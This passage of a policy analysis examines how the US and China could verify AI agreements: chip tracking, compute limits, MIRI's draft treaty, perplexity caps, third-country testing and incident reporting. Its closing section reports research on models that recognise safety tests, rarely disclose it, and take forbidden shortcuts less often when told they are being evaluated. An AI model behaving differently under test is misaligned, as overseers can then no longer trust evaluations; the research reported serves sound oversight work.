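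Each government would also have reason to doubt reports from chips designed in the other's country, such as Nvidia's or Huawei's. Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem because engineers from both countries could examine them before installation. Some versions could also be fitted to chips already in use. A tap copies the data passing between chips so that checkers can compare it with the declared work. A power meter reveals less, but helps show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust.

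Engineers have begun to build these systems. The hardware company amodo is developing a recomputation pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* to discuss how to get evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights.

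The pilots are valuable because earlier work was mostly designs on paper. But a frontier data centre has tens of thousands of chips, and a state would put far more effort into defeating the equipment than a test team can. Scher and Thiergart had estimated that, with strong political support, engineers could probably design and test one version of the off-chip hardware in under two years. That support has not materialised. Their report first appeared in November 2024, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

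Using several kinds of checks together would make a violation more likely to be caught. If three independent checks each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5 per cent. With six checks, the chance would be above 98 per cent. But the checks might not be fully independent, because a government able to silence whistleblowers could also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

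Harack and colleagues rate whether states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious work. They think states can already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender accepts the risk that the knowledge will be misused. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could within five years. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then, so the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen would probably be hard to verify.

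### Counting computing power

A limit on training computation is the easiest limit on advanced AI to monitor, according to War on the Rocks, because data centres and their power sources are visible and an agreement could require the centres to hand over logs. Inspectors have to confirm that the known data centres did what their owners declared and that there are no others.

A declared data centre might have 20,000 H100 chips. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its peak rate for low-precision work, the site can perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them, about 10²⁴ operations remain unaccounted for each month. At that rate, the site would need about eight years to hide a training run that broke a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but only about a month if the limit were 10²⁴.

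The limit also determines how small a hidden site the inspectors have to find. At the same speed, a secret group of chips would reach each limit in roughly the following time:

| Limit on one training run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 1 week | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 200 years | 3 years | 4 months |

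*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, treats a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s as detectable. It also says that this figure rests on a single analysis and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. Even if the figure is right, it is reassuring only if the limit on training runs is high. Intelligence agencies would have four months to find such a site before it finished a run that reached a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but little more than a day if the limit were 10²⁴.

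Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply chain is narrow. Tracking would also help if developers learned to spread one training run across many small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume they will.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that governments could adopt in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement. But American export checks don't cover chips made in China, and China is building up its own supply. To track those chips, Washington would need access to Chinese chip factories, and Beijing would presumably ask for the same access to the factories that supply American companies.

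*How to Catch a GPU* also leaves out how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. It adds that legal and commercial objections may stop verification before technical limits do.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most demanding proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025. They want to prevent the creation of superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they believe nobody knows how to make it safe. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council governing the agreement.

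The draft would work as follows:

- It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²².
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices could later replace some inspections.
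- Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, using power records, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.
- Governments would ban research that advanced AI toward superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify.

The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would forbid training a comparable model in the same way. Scher and colleagues argue that this caution is justified because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs. The draft would still let people use existing models that are safe.

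The 16-chip rule makes sense given such low limits. By the figures in the table, a group of that size would need two years for a forbidden run. But it could complete a run of 10²² operations in a week, so some runs that need approval could go undetected under the draft. The rule would also bring many universities and ordinary companies under international monitoring, a much broader reach than New START's inspections of declared bases.

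The ban on research would be even harder to check, even with the draft's interviews and whistleblowers, because developing a better training method takes far less equipment than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores how to enforce such bans, warns that governments could misuse the verification tools and that evaders could learn from the research.

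Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, besides risking leaks, their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian control. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. Only someone who thought the alternative was a substantial risk of human extinction would accept these drawbacks. A government mainly worried about terrorists could ask for far less, and would not need to know where every small group of chips was.

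### Finding a rule that someone can measure

The draft limits computing because computing is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is. But as training methods improve, developers can get a more capable model from the same number of operations. If efficiency doubled every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, about twice the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady.

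OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss is

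L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the correct piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Better prediction means a lower score.

Each company would adopt limits based partly on this score. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on broadly similar limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

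Perplexity has advantages as a basis for a rule because it is a number and measures what the model has learned as well as what the developer spent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), agreed on 4 December that the loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but said it has serious drawbacks as a limit. The score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and write code. If a limit covered only pretraining, he expects companies would do more reinforcement learning instead, which he warns may be more dangerous. He adds that each company measures loss on its own code, so their scores cannot be compared.

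Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence of how much a perplexity limit would miss. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of closed models, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, and a cap would give companies a new reason to concentrate on training after pretraining.

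Choosing the text would be even harder for a US–China agreement, because no Chinese laboratory can read OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal code. A shared test would need text that neither side's models had seen in training, and the two countries would have to agree on how to divide it into pieces, since models do this differently. The checkers would also need the pretrained model, which a company may never release, and proof that the finished product was built from it.

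The United States could calculate the score of a Chinese model whose pretrained weights were public, as Ivanov did, but China would need OpenAI's or Anthropic's help to do the same for their closed models. Even publishing the scores lets competitors see more clearly where a company stands, which Pachocki wrote was why OpenAI had hesitated to do it.

Verification can show only whether a country has kept to the rule. Baker and colleagues stress that even perfect proof that a model stayed below a limit would not show that the limit reduces the danger. Pachocki would use other measurements alongside perplexity, and a treaty would need to do the same. A cap on computing, a perplexity score and a test of whether the model helps users work with pathogens would each miss something, but a developer would find it harder to get around all three than any one.

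## Could either side accept the other's assessments without intrusive inspection?

The United States and China could rely on some of each other's safety findings without sending inspectors into laboratories or data centres, but only narrow ones, mostly about models already released. They could test each other's downloadable models, agree on test methods, use testers in a third country, report accidents to each other, or let an outside body audit their regulators. None of these five arrangements would give Washington full answers to all four questions about the Shanghai report.

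### Testing models that anyone can download

If the Shanghai developer publishes its model's weights, American officials hardly need the laboratory's report. CAISI can download the model, as it did with GLM-5.2, and have its own experts ask it about viruses. The accuracy of the result doesn't depend on anyone in China being honest, and CAISI knows exactly which file it tested.

But this kind of test comes too late to prevent a release. CAISI could do little more than warn hospitals and companies that sell synthetic DNA if it found that the model could coach an amateur through growing a pathogen. The test would also reveal little about a stronger model the developer was using privately.

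As one remedy, developers could send the weights to both governments a few weeks before publishing them. They would give up little secrecy, since the weights would soon be public anyway. Z.ai spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 before releasing it, and foreign testers could have used the same two weeks. Early access would require the developer's consent but no site visit. The developer would also have to accept that the foreign testers might find a flaw and not disclose it.

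The arrangement is also unequal, because the leading American models are closed. Chinese evaluators can test them only if the companies grant access, and they cannot remove the safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Dong writes that, from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. She also complains that access to models such as Mythos depends more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records.

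If each country tested only the models the other had published, the United States could examine some of China's best models, but China could examine only second-tier American ones. Chinese developers might also stop publishing if American test results kept leading to bad publicity or sanctions, and the United States would then lose its easiest access to Chinese models.

### Sharing methods and testing at home

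Knight and Singer's Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) proposes that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers without disclosing exactly what they find. Each country would keep testing its own models. Their specialists would compare how to organise red teams, how to use AI models as attackers in place of human experts, and how to test a model inside a product that writes code or browses the web. They would not share the specific tactics that make a model misbehave.

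Knight and Singer also apply this to biology. In a wet-lab proxy study, people with different levels of training work in a secure laboratory, and the experimenters measure whether an AI model helps them make a substance faster or more accurately than published literature alone would. The two countries could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless substance can stand in for a dangerous one. They would not have to reveal how the experimenters got the model to help.

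An agreed method would also settle basic matters such as the number of participants. Suppose 20 per cent of people succeed without the model and 40 per cent with it. A study with 20 people in each group would have less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need about 80 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance. Without a common standard, a small Chinese study and a large American one could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, even if both sides were honest.

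Knight and Singer would also discuss safeguards that work from outside a model, such as content filters and limits on use. They would exclude any method that requires access to a model's inner workings.

With a shared method, CAISI could be more confident that the Shanghai test covered the right danger and that the testers were competent. It would still have to trust the testers' account of the result and of which model produced it.

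Knight and Singer's example from gene editing has the same limitation. In 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in China, revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies. After an international outcry, and without foreign inspectors, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to children, and set up a national ethics committee. The case shows that China can adopt a safety rule other countries want, at least when it has its own reasons to. But Knight and Singer say only that many of China's rules now match Western ones "on paper", and the world learned of the experiment because He Jiankui announced it.

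### Which safety work can rivals share?

Test methods are hard to share without also sharing ways to make AI more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Evaluators use such techniques to find the limits of what a model can do, but this one also improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products.

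Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways cooperation on safety could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They then compare four areas of work.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Revealing details of hardware, or a hidden back door in the checking tool | Better |
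| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One country bending the standard to its own advantage | Better |
| Shared infrastructure | A computing cluster for safety research | A partner using the computers to build dangerous systems | Worse |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Revealing secrets or techniques that improve a model | Worse |

Verification research does well in this comparison because it often confirms a claim that both sides already know about. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of back doors by developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws. This kind of sharing has Cold War precedents. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.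 The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them.

Some American and Chinese researchers also know each other. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

Evaluations are among the harder things for the two governments to share, which is discouraging for anyone who wants them to accept each other's test results. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. But the United States doesn't need China's help to test chatbots for bias. It would most like to have Chinese results on biology and hacking, where sharing is riskiest.

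These ratings are judgments based on the technology, because rivals have little record of cooperating on AI safety. They cover the risks but not the benefits. Bucknall and colleagues say that governments should not rule out cooperation in the two harder areas.

### Testing in a third country

Dong thinks repeatable tests by third parties would let governments begin cooperating while trust is scarce, so they are wrong to try to rebuild trust first. Hans Blix made a similar point when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) quotes him comparing the agency's inspections to those of a lift company. He said a sign stating that the building's owner had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from the company.

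Government testers already work together, but mostly with those of friendly countries. The international network of AI safety institutes has run a pilot exercise using two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. China was not a founding member of the network. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. In 2026 Britain's AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart and announced a joint statement with Germany on collaboration. Even among these allies, joint testing has not led to mutual recognition, because the institutes share methods and findings but do not approve models for one another.

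Suppose the United States and China agreed to have a laboratory in Singapore run a biology test on an AI model, using a test both had approved, and send them the same report. Officials from both countries could visit the laboratory and watch its staff at work, much as the FDA watched European inspectors. Neither government would control the report, so both would have more reason to trust it. They would still need the developer's help to confirm that the tested model was the one in use.

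To test a closed model, either the developer has to send the weights to the testers or the testers have to send their questions to the developer. OpenAI would be unlikely to send its weights, its most valuable file, to Singapore. If the testers instead sent their questions to OpenAI's servers, the company could record them and train its next model on them. Good questions about pathogens are also dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the questions private, but these are only demonstrations.

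Secrecy also conflicts with repeatability. If the test questions are public, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, but a developer can train a model to pass it. If the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust the testers.

As a compromise, each government could write half the questions and keep them secret from the other. The laboratory might draw 100 questions from each half. Suppose the Shanghai developer had obtained the Chinese questions and trained its model to refuse them, but the model still gave dangerous answers to 10 per cent of other questions. The model would give no dangerous answers to the Chinese questions and about ten to the American ones. The difference would alert the laboratory to the coaching.

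Finding a host that both sides consider neutral would also be hard. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's institute could discuss AI risks with each country separately. But the institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, so Beijing might see it as an American partner. Singapore has its own testing platform, and Dong lists the country among the places whose scientists should help develop verifiable safety. However, Singapore belongs to the US-led Pax Silica coalition, and Washington worries about chips passing through it to China. Beijing may still find Singapore easier to accept than Britain.

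### Reporting accidents

Either government could also tell the other when an AI system had gone badly wrong. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a voluntary channel for this in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The two countries would use it to share urgent technical facts.

Their definition of an incident is narrow. An AI system must have malfunctioned, behaved unexpectedly, or been taken over or misused by someone else, in a way that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly becomes less reliable would not count. The channel also would not handle attacks that one government attributes to the other, or disputes over blame.

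Existing hotlines are poorly suited to this purpose. The line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh would therefore put civilians in charge and have them exchange routine messages between emergencies. The State Department could run the American end with CAISI's help, and China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with CAC's help.

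Suppose the Shanghai model passed its test in March, and in June an agent built on it broke into hospital computers in several countries. If Beijing notified CAISI of the incident, CAISI would learn that the March test had missed something or that the model had since changed. Washington would have more reason to believe this notice than the passing result, because a government rarely benefits from falsely reporting its own failures.

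The exception would be a deliberate attack that Beijing described as a malfunction. Because the channel would not deal with blame, American intelligence agencies would have to judge for themselves whether an incident was deliberate.

A lack of notices would not be reassuring. If the Chinese government learned of half the serious incidents in its territory and reported four out of five of those, the US government would hear about only 40 per cent of them. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries have underdeveloped systems for reporting incidents at home. They would have the two governments start exchanging notices anyway, because building those systems could take longer than the risks allow.

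A later IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would help most in judging safety tests, because each side could ask why the other's tests had failed to predict an incident. The channel the two governments agreed to in September could develop in this direction.

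### Certifying a country's regulator

Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify countries instead of companies or models. National officials would go on supervising their own developers, and the international body would check whether they did so properly. The system would work in four steps:

1. The body sets minimum safety standards with the help of national regulators.
2. Each country puts them into law. For example, it might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
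3. The body audits whether the country has the right laws and enforces them.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

The national regulator would act as a "firewall" between developers and foreigners. Only Chinese officials would enter the Shanghai developer's offices, and the auditors would examine the officials' work. Trager and colleagues think international inspection of the most advanced companies would probably spread their secrets.

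The model comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if their government fails to meet ICAO standards. China's aviation law accepts foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. Both countries therefore use ICAO standards when deciding whether to rely on foreign regulators.

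Trager and colleagues report that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Aircraft also improved enormously in that time, so audits can explain only part of the decline. A regulator with a good reputation can still make a terrible mistake, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. If the Shanghai developer's regulator were certified, Washington would know that the regulator was generally capable but still couldn't be sure it had assessed this model correctly.

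The United States could not currently pass such an audit because it does not license frontier models. Trager and colleagues had expected in 2023 that leading AI countries would adopt licensing or something close to it. China would also have trouble passing, because its compulsory tests leave out the dangers that an international standard would probably prioritize.

The penalty would also be weaker than in aviation. An airline needs permission to land, but people can download an open-weight model in a country that has banned it. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so threatening to cut them off is somewhat less effective.

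Trager and colleagues recognise that powerful countries have less in common on AI than on aviation, and that some might use the audits to learn about their rivals. Even setting a standard could require revealing secrets. Suppose an American company discovered how to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. The licensing threshold would then need to fall, but the United States would not want to explain why. It could recommend a lower threshold without giving a reason, but Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that a reason existed.

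### Models that recognise tests

Of the five arrangements, all except incident notification depend on safety tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Even if close allies such as Britain and the United States trusted each other completely and ran the same test, both could be wrong about how the model would behave in use.

Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not show how often the model reached the right answer or changed its behaviour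 as a result.

Testers cannot rely on a model to disclose when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports the British institute's earlier finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often but disclosed this more often.

Chinese models have been catching up with American ones in detecting safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research company Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in only a few months.

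The evidence on how much this affects behaviour is mixed. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 during its own safety audits and found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But in a forum post on these results, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

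In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but forbidden shortcut 34 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the instructions began by stating that this was a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed. The experiment used a single artificial situation, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

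In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A wrong explanation shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. Test results can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

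Repeating a test does not solve this problem. If laboratories in Washington, Shanghai and Singapore all gave Fable 5.2 the version of peralice's test with the extra line, they would probably all get about 7 per cent. Their agreement would be evidence that they were honest and competent, but it would not show how often the model took shortcuts when nobody mentioned a test. Hsu and Arnesen could look for a gap between test results and ordinary use because OpenAI has records of how people use its models. A foreign tester would not normally see those records.

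Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, argues that outside testers need deeper access, including to a model's inner workings, so that they can look for signs that the model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. Knight and Singer want to keep that kind of access out of US–China cooperation. Testers already have it for open-weight models, which strengthens the case for starting with those. For closed models, test awareness makes intrusive verification harder to avoid.

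Washington could probably put more weight on a foreign test of a model's biological knowledge than on a foreign finding that the model behaves well. Testers with the weights can check whether a model can explain how to grow a virus by retraining it to answer and examining what it produces. But to find out whether an agent would escape its operators' control when it had the chance, they have to see how it behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested.

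| Arrangement | What each side accepts | Access needed | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing open-weight models | Only its own results | A downloaded copy | Unreleased models and, for China, the leading American ones |
| Shared test methods | That the other side's tests are well designed | Meetings between specialists | Whether the reported results are true, and which model produced them |
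| Tests in a third country | A third party's result for one model | The developer's cooperation, through its weights or a secure connection | Whether the same model is in use, and what else the developer has |
| Incident notification | The other side's factual account of an accident | A staffed contact point in each country | Accidents that the other side misses or hides, and who caused them |
| Certification of countries | An outside body's finding that the other regulator is capable | The regulator's laws, records and staff | Whether the regulator was right about a particular model |
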